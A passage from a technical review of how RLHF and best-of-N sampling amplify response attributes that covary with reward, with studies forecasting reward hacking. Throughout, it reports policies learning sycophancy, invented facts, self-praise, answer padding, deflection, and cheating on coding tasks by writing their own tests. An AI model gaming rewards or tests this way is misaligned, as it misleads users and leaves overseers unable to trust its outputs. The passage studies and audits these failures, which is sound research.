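The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the responses have the attribute and zero when all or none do. Optimization reweights the responses that a policy already produces, so it can't make an attribute more common if it never occurs or always occurs. Shapira and colleagues point out that a policy that gives factual answers regardless of what the user believes has almost no sycophancy for optimization to amplify.

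Here p is the probability that the policy's response to a given prompt has the attribute, not the share of all its responses that have it. For example, a policy might use lists in every how-to guide and never in conversation, so that half of its responses have lists. For each prompt, p is then either 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero and even a large reward for lists changes nothing.

A rare attribute can still become common under strong optimization. The exact formula implies that

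new odds = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) with the attribute / average of e^(r/β) without it)

In the example, this ratio is 4.42 at β = 1, which raises the share of long answers from 50% to 82%. If only 1% of answers had been long, with the same rewards in each group, the share would have risen to 4.3%. This is a much smaller change in percentage points but a fourfold increase. Training again from the new policy would multiply the odds again.

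### Best-of-N

Best-of-N depends only on how responses rank. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If that response is one of the N draws, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Since it could be any of the N draws, best-of-N multiplies its original probability by N · U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues therefore obtain

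change in frequency = N · Cov(W, U^(N−1))

This formula is exact when no two responses tie. For N = 2, it reduces to p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the probability that a random long response outscores a random short one. In the example, A is 0.96, so best-of-2 raises the share of long responses from 0.50 to 0.73. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.91.

If length had no effect on the reward, best-of-4 would still raise the share of long answers to 0.76, because good answers tend to be long. The share of good answers would be 0.94 with or without a length bonus of 0.5, because the bonus is too small to lift a bad answer above a good one. In best-of-N, it only affects the choice between answers of equal quality.

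### How much of the change comes from quality

With an additive reward like the one in the example, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(W, r) = 0.5 · Var(W) + 2 · Cov(W, Q) = 0.125 + 0.30 = 0.425

The first part comes from the causal effect of length and the second from quality. Under weak optimization, about 71% of the increase in length would therefore occur even if the reward model ignored length. The table shows what happens as optimization gets stronger:

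| β | Long answers, predicted by Cov/β | Long answers, exact | Long answers if length had no effect | Good answers, exact | Good answers if length had no effect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The simple formula overshoots at β = 1 and gives an impossible share at β = 0.5, but it correctly predicts an increase.

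An auditor who wants to predict how much longer answers will get needs the association, including the part due to quality. A prediction based on the causal effect alone would be too small. The auditor also needs the causal effect to work out how much of the increase quality doesn't explain, which at β = 1 is the difference between 0.82 and 0.73. Without it, the auditor might attribute the whole increase to length bias, and a developer who then removed that bias would find that answers still got longer.

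The split also changes during training. Shapira and colleagues prove that as 1/β increases, the attribute's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. In the example, this covariance has fallen from 0.425 to 0.171 by β = 1, and the share due to length itself has risen from 29% to 44%. Most answers are good by then, so quality has less influence on which ones gain probability.

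### The formula in real training

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance formula in 54 reinforcement learning runs. They retrained a reward model to give more or less reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. They made eight such versions, plus a control version with the original preferences, and trained a small Qwen policy against each of the nine from six starting points.

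Before the runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and made two forecasts. One used each attribute's within-prompt covariance with the change in reward. The other used the covariances between attributes and each attribute's causal effect, which they measured by deleting the attribute from a response and leaving the rest unchanged. They excluded two of the altered reward models because many responses reached the length limit.

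For the remaining six, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length after 200 training steps, while the causal forecast explained 50%. Almost all of the gap came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% of the change and the causal forecast 7%. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, this is because the reward models that rewarded headers more also gave higher rewards to the longer responses in which headers appeared. Deleting the headers barely shortens those responses, so the causal measurement doesn't capture this incentive.

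These percentages depend on a multiplier that the researchers fitted to the results for each attribute. At the theoretical optimum, the multiplier would have been 1/β = 200. The fitted values were between 41 and 49, so the policies had moved only about a quarter as far. Early in training, the multiplier depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on β. The same relationship appears in evolutionary biology as part of the Price equation, in which natural selection changes a trait's average by its covariance with fitness.

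Further runs with different values of β were consistent with this. Formatting initially increased at about the same rate for each β, then leveled off at 3.9 extra elements per response with β = 0.01 and 7.4 with β = 0.0025, although the theory predicts a fourfold difference. Covariances measured before training therefore predict the direction and relative size of changes more reliably than their absolute size.

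The forecasts can also go out of date. In a test with a reward model that rewarded formatting less, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. At β = 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. At β = 0.005, it had become an incentive to add formatting, a reversal they could not explain. They recommend repeating the measurement at a checkpoint during training.

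Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, illustrate that the effect of optimization on an attribute depends on the attribute's covariance with the reward, not with the reward model's error. They suggested wrong answers to factual questions and compared responses that adopted the suggestion with responses that did not. Two stronger reward models, used as the standard of quality, scored the sycophantic responses 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, while the reward models used in training scored both groups similarly. The training reward models therefore overrated sycophancy relative to its quality, but gave the policy little incentive to increase it. After training, the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion was within 0.09 of its starting level.

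One of the training reward models, based on Qwen, gave extra reward to invented facts. When asked about laws, studies and towns that don't exist, the starting policies made up details in 83% and 95% of cases. The policies trained against this reward model did so in 97% to 100% of cases. These comparisons use answers to different questions, so they only approximate the within-prompt covariance, but the results fit the formula.

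### When the extra length does harm

In the worked example, the reward for length slightly improves quality. At β = 1, the share of good answers is 0.91 with the length effect and 0.88 without it. The covariance formula explains why when Q takes the place of W:

Cov(Q, r) = 2 · Var(Q) + 0.5 · Cov(Q, W) = 0.50 + 0.075

The length effect contributes the 0.075. Since the reference policy's long answers are usually good, rewarding length also favors good answers. The length effect does harm only if length is undesirable in itself or the policy learns to lengthen answers in ways that don't correlate with quality.

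If a good answer is worth 1, the length effect does more harm than good under weak optimization only when being long lowers an answer's value to the reader by more than 0.6. That threshold falls to 0.32 at β = 1 and to 0.06 at β = 0.5. The same bias can therefore start out helpful and become harmful, because as optimization continues there are fewer bad answers left for the length effect to remove, but it still makes more of the good ones long.

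Length must also be able to replace quality, not just vary separately from it. If long and short answers were equally likely to be good, the length effect would raise the share of long answers to 0.62 at β = 1 and leave the share of good answers at 0.88. A long bad answer would score 0.5, compared with 2.0 for a short good one.

This changes if the reward keeps growing with length. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is a bad answer with so much padding that its reward is 4.0, and that these responses replace some of the short bad ones. The share of good answers then rises and falls:

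| β | Good answers | Heavily padded answers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Before optimization | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 82% |

An audit based on averages would barely detect the problem, because the covariance between quality and reward is 0.573 with the padded answers and 0.575 without them.

Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in their experiments with a gold reward model. They show that the simplest kind of error can't produce it. If the reward is quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of reward brings on average

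Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. The rest of the gain is noise, but quality never falls. A decline requires a different distribution of errors or, as with the padded answers, errors that depend on what the response is like.

### Rare, very high rewards

The factor e^(r/β) gives high rewards more weight as β shrinks, so a few high-reward responses can matter more than the difference in average reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the change. In a numerical example of this kind, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the user, one in 20 earns 5 and the rest earn 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.25, so the covariance formula predicts more agreement. If half of the answers agree at first, 53% do at β = 4, but only 25% do at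 β = 1, because the few corrections that earn 5 then carry most of the weight.

Differences in the spread of rewards can have the same effect without any unusual responses. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the variance matters more relative to the mean as β gets smaller. Suppose long answers average 0.5 less reward than short ones but have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Optimization then makes answers shorter if β is above 1.25 and longer if it is below.

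For best-of-N, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive a similar result for correct and incorrect answers. The highest of N normally distributed rewards is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation, the best incorrect answer catches up at about

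N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

With a difference in means of 1, this happens at N ≈ 7 if the difference in standard deviations is 0.5, and at N ≈ 3,000 if it is 0.25. The formula gives only a rough scale, not the exact N at which accuracy peaks, but a small error in the measured spread can change the result greatly. The argument applies to long and short answers as well as to correct and incorrect ones.

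Extreme rewards affect reinforcement learning more than they affect best-of-N. In the example with padding, best-of-16 picks a padded answer in 1.6% of cases whether that answer's reward is 4 or 40, because it ranks first either way. With a reward of 40, almost every answer from the optimal policy at β = 1 would be padded. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the reward that best-of-N can reach grows only as a power of log N, which protects best-of-N from the most severe failures possible in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

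Best-of-N can still fail if the top-ranked responses are bad. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) plot average quality against reward rank and prove that best-of-N can get worse with larger N only if this curve turns downward somewhere. At N = 64, almost half of the responses it selects come from the top 1% by reward, so a downturn there has a large effect on best-of-N even though it barely affects average accuracy.

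Whether the curve turns down depends on the reward model's errors. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, more samples always help. If very large errors are common enough, as in the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, best-of-N eventually does no better than picking at random. It can do worse than random, even with normal errors, if the errors vary most among bad responses.

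Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task with checkable answers. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on the code task peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32.

A measure of accuracy among the top-ranked responses was a good predictor of where limiting N would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good. This suggests that serious failures at the top are uncommon and often occur in reward models that also rank poorly overall. However, each prompt had only 32 responses, too few to reveal a problem as rare as the one-in-1,000 padded answer.

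## Experiments that compare measurements with later hacking

According to the covariance formula, two attributes with the same causal effect on the reward can spread at very different speeds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing this directly by attaching a bonus of the same size to different attributes and recording when a policy began to exploit each one.

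### Equal bonuses, different starting times

Their environment, CHERRL, uses a language model as a judge instead of a trained reward model. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a written list of criteria. A second judge checks whether the answer has one chosen feature, and the policy's reward is

reward = clean score + α · b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.5, as in the main experiments, the feature is worth half of the clean scale. The researchers log the two parts separately, so they can tell whether a rise in reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

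They tested four features: particular words, blessings, self-praise and a rigid output format. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. For training they used GRPO, which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They considered hacking to have begun once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold.

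| Dataset | Feature with the bonus | Odds ratio with task success | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | – | never |
| HealthBench | Format | – | never |

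An accurate estimate of the causal effect would have been near 0.5 in all eight runs, plus or minus any amount the first judge awards for the feature. A developer could not have used it to predict that one bias would take hold after 68 steps, another after 478, and two not at all.

Wang, Hao and colleagues call this speed of onset discoverability and explain it by the odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A feature that is more common in successful answers gets reinforced along with whatever made those answers succeed. Among the six runs with hacking, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With so few runs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The odds ratios also come from the first 60 steps of training, when the policy was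 already learning.

The odds ratios look too similar to explain such large differences in timing. Suppose half of the answers without the feature succeed, and success adds 0.5 to the clean score. At an odds ratio of 0.53, 35% of the answers with the feature succeed, and their average total reward is 0.42 higher than that of answers without it. At 1.09, it is 0.51 higher. These incentives differ by about a fifth, but on VerInstruct, hacking took four times as long to begin for self-praise as for words.

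How common a feature is at the start may matter more. If every step multiplies the odds of a feature by the same factor, a feature found in one answer in 1,000 takes about three times as long to reach half of all answers as one found in one in 10. In practice the rare feature may spread even more slowly, or not at all, because training can't reinforce a feature that never appears in the sampled answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two of the runs showed no hacking.

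They also repeated two runs with other bonuses:

| Run | α | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Hacking began at step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 316 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 262 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 133 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 91 |
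| HealthBench, words | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 70 |

The paper concludes that features with lower odds ratios took longer to discover at every bonus size, but at α = 0.3 and α = 1.0, the words on HealthBench had both the lower odds ratio and the earlier onset. The same is true at all three values of α when the odds ratios are taken from the first 30 steps.

A larger bonus brought the onset forward, though less than one might expect. For format, even the shift from step 316 to 262 may be an artifact of how onset is defined. The average bonus equals α times the share of answers with the feature, so with a larger α it passes a fixed threshold at a smaller share. The share reached 30% at step 311 or 312 whatever the bonus. The bonus size may have had a limited effect because GRPO usually divides the gap between each answer's reward and its group's average by the spread of rewards in that group, which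 cancels much of the difference between a small bonus and a large one.

Once hacking had begun, the frequency of every feature except format rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this difference in speed, which they call exploitability, to how hard each feature is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for words, blessings and self-praise, but in only 66% for format. A developer can run this check in an afternoon without using the reward model.

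Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4, the policies rewarded for words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

### The sign of a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy with best-of-N, where the outcome is easy to observe. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

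The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model, which was not told to agree or disagree. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favored agreement and less often where it favored correction.

This success follows partly from the experiment's design, because the same reward model's scores determine both the gap and the selected answer. The experiment also provides evidence that a gap measured on answers that one model wrote on request can carry over to another model's ordinary answers. This is useful for auditing a behavior that the policy shows too rarely to sample.

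The agreeing answers were wrong, so the two groups also differed in quality. The gap is therefore an association that includes the reward for correctness, and it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement itself on the reward. The association is the right quantity for predicting the direction in which best-of-N will shift agreement.

A count of prompts is less useful for predicting the overall change. The reward model favored correction on most prompts, yet the policy was more sycophantic over the whole set after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, than before. The count doesn't include the size of each gap or how often the policy agreed before training.

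Best-of-N can favor an attribute even when a matched-pair test correctly finds that the attribute has no causal effect on reward. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four public reward models showed no bias toward a keyword when the responses being compared had similar content. During best-of-N, they still gave higher average rewards to responses with the keyword, because the policy wrote better responses when it used the keyword.

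### How much of a preference reaches the policy

The size of a change is harder to forecast than its direction. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured the same preference in a reward model and in the policies trained against it. To detect whether a company trains on its users' documents, they placed a marker in some documents and, when it was present, gave favorable feedback to answers with an odd stylistic pattern, such as a string of emojis or a meaningless signature in capitals. These examples made up 1% of the training data.

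On one dataset, the reward model scored an answer with the pattern 0.48 higher when the document had the marker. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log probability of the pattern by 0.08, which increases the probability by about 8%. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12. Chen and colleagues divide the second figure by the first for each dataset and conclude that about 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference reached the policy.

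These percentages aren't true shares, because they divide a change in log probability by a difference in reward. At the theoretical optimum, a reward advantage of 0.48 would add 0.48/β to the log probability if nothing else differed. The researchers set β to 0.04 for GRPO, which gives an increase of 12. The policies had achieved less than 1% of that increase. The reward figure also compares one answer under two different documents, so some of the difference could be an offset that applies to every answer about the marked document and has no effect on a policy. The researchers balanced the average feedback for marked and unmarked documents to limit this problem.

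Their other results are more useful for an auditor. The effect on the policy weakened when the examples made up 0.5% of the data and almost vanished at 0.1%. Signatures produced a much stronger effect than punctuation. Patterns that the starting model almost never produces, such as a single rare symbol, fail because the policy doesn't generate them often enough to learn that they increase the reward. The training algorithm and the base model made no significant difference.

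Results also varied widely between repeated runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without documents, the test on the first dataset detected about two thirds of the policies trained with documents. The rest were trained the same way but showed no detectable change. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about whether an audit's forecast was right.

### Forecasts from the starting policy

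Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, made forecasts for individual runs and committed to some of them in advance. They studied cheating on coding and arithmetic tasks, not style. The policy earns its reward by passing a weak test, and can cheat, for instance by writing its own test function. A stronger test catches the cheating but takes more resources to run, so the researchers applied it to only some of the passing answers and penalized any hack they caught. They wanted to know which ways of choosing those answers would stop the hacking.

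For each design, they sampled answers to about 1,000 prompts from the policy at the start of the run, applied the checks and penalties, and calculated a quantity J. With K answers to a prompt, and before any division by the spread of rewards,

J = sum over prompts of (1/K) · Σ (reward of a hack − average reward of the K answers)

where the inner sum runs over the hacks. For a single prompt, this is exactly the covariance between hacking and reward, so J applies the covariance formula to the reward after penalties. A negative J predicts that hacking will die out.

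The sign of J correctly predicted whether hacking would be suppressed or persist in 33 of 39 runs. Hacking counted as suppressed if it ended below 2% of answers and as persistent if it ended at 10% or more. Of the 16 forecasts made before the run started, 13 were right, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. Some of the correct forecasts were not obvious. On the LeetCode coding problems, the method predicted that hacking would persist when the strong test covered 10% of passing answers, and hacking ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. At 20% coverage, it predicted that hacking would be suppressed, and hacking ended below 0.3% in both runs.

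The size of J did not reliably predict how much hacking followed. One selection rule made J more negative than a simpler rule did and still ended with more hacking, 48% compared with 31%. Four of the six misses came from designs with a very heavy penalty, and in two of those J was barely negative, at −0.002. Many of the 39 runs repeat the same design with a different random seed, so they are not 39 independent tests. Li and colleagues also did not compare J with a simple rule of thumb. All the runs lasted only 40 steps and began when about a quarter of answers already showed hacking, so they did not test whether J can predict if a rare behavior will become common.

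Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the onset of hacking in 325 training runs on coding tasks, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. The same starting policy could reach it at very different times, depending on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt.

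One simulator tracks, for each prompt, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It was fitted to 10 runs of a small model and then used to predict when hacking would start in eight new training setups for a larger one. Its error for the median onset was 11.3%. Using five real runs of the target setup to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows that onset times are very noisy. The simulator needs examples of hacking, so it can't replace an audit of an untested reward model. But its results mean that measuring the reward model alone can't determine when hacking will start.

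### Forecasts that expire

In their experiment with altered reward models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast hacking as well as changes in formatting and length. They measured hacking as "rent", the original reward model's score minus the average score from two stronger reward models, with all scores standardized. To forecast it, they calculated the within-prompt covariance between rent, used in place of the attribute, and the change in reward.

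This forecast's ranking of six altered reward models by their effect on rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. With only six models, the reversal could have been chance, but it recurred in a repetition with equalized reward spreads (−0.60) and in another with GRPO (−0.83). A short pilot run would have misled a developer just as badly, because ranking the reward models by rent around step 25 gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them at step 200.

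The forecasts for formatting and length still held at step 200. Almost all of the late change in rent came from the stronger models' scores, and the features that the researchers tracked did not explain it. Knowing which surface attributes a policy will adopt is therefore not enough to predict how much quality will suffer.

The forecast held for longer when the researchers made a more ordinary change, replacing the original reward model with one of three better ones. The predicted order for rent and for the stronger models' scores was then right both early and at step 200. None of these replacements reduced the reward for headers. In the main experiment, the policies that moved furthest from their starting point had trained against reward models that did reduce it. This difference is consistent with the reversal, but the explanation is exploratory. In a later test, policies again moved further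 after a cut in the reward for formatting, but this time the stronger models' scores did not fall with the distance.

### Benchmark accuracy and trained policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, so several groups have checked whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. Liu, Yao and colleagues did this with RM-Bench, which varies correctness and style independently. They compared four reward models, which differed in their training data, with the four policies trained against them using PPO. The reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat prompts produced policies that lost less of their score when an evaluation adjusted for length and Markdown. This is the most direct comparison between a benchmark for style and the style of trained policies, but it has only four data points.

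The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance across tasks in mathematics, code and safety was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench. These p-values correspond to 12 data points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task, so the points are not independent. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code answers tend to share one style. This choice adds some flexibility to the analysis of an already small sample.

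*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of low-compute tests meant to predict the result of full training, and compared them with people's votes on the trained policies. According to a summary by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, where reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

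*Rent-Seeking Language Models* illustrates the second finding. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies against two kinds of reward model with matched accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident details, which led to the invented facts described earlier. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions. A developer could not have predicted from the accuracy score which problem would occur.

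*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy on a benchmark with their results in best-of-N sampling and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results, but for PPO they were only a helpful signal. Performance after PPO could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the reward model with the highest score was not always the best one to train against.

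The difference is likely because accuracy and best-of-N depend only on how responses rank, while PPO also depends on the size of the rewards and moves the policy toward responses that the benchmark doesn't contain. One part of RewardBench 2 does take reward size into account. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the differences in reward among correct answers are smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. This resembles a matched-pair test, except that the answers differ in content rather than style.

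### The missing comparison

No study appears to have applied stratification, matched pairs, rewrites and controlled perturbations to the same reward models and then trained policies against them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues come closest, comparing the within-prompt covariance with one kind of controlled perturbation, deleting an attribute. The covariance forecast did better in their main experiment and in two further comparisons. With GRPO, it explained 75% of the changes, while the deletion forecast explained 55%. With better reward models, the figures were 77% and 30%.

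Length accounts for much of the gap in the main experiment, but deletion can also mislead when attributes interact. Removing headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. Removing one kind of formatting lowers the score much less while the other kind remains. An auditor who tested each attribute separately would therefore underestimate how much formatting as a whole raises this reward model's scores.

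A four-way comparison would be most informative if the correct answer were known. Researchers could add a fixed bonus for length to several reward models, as CHERRL does with its judge, and see how closely each method recovers the difference between the versions with and without the bonus. They could then train policies at several values of β, with repeated runs for each, and compare the estimates with the changes in length and quality. They would need a separate measure of quality, because a method could recover the bonus exactly even if it gave little information about whether the longer answers are worse.

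They would also have to choose which policy's responses to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed how much their reward models rewarded each attribute, then checked the size of the change by deleting the attribute from responses. For list markers, the average change was 0.88 standard deviations on responses from before reinforcement learning, but 0.32 on responses from policies after 600 training steps, with the same reward models and deletion rule. For headers and bold text, the two figures were much closer, at 0.73 and 0.64.
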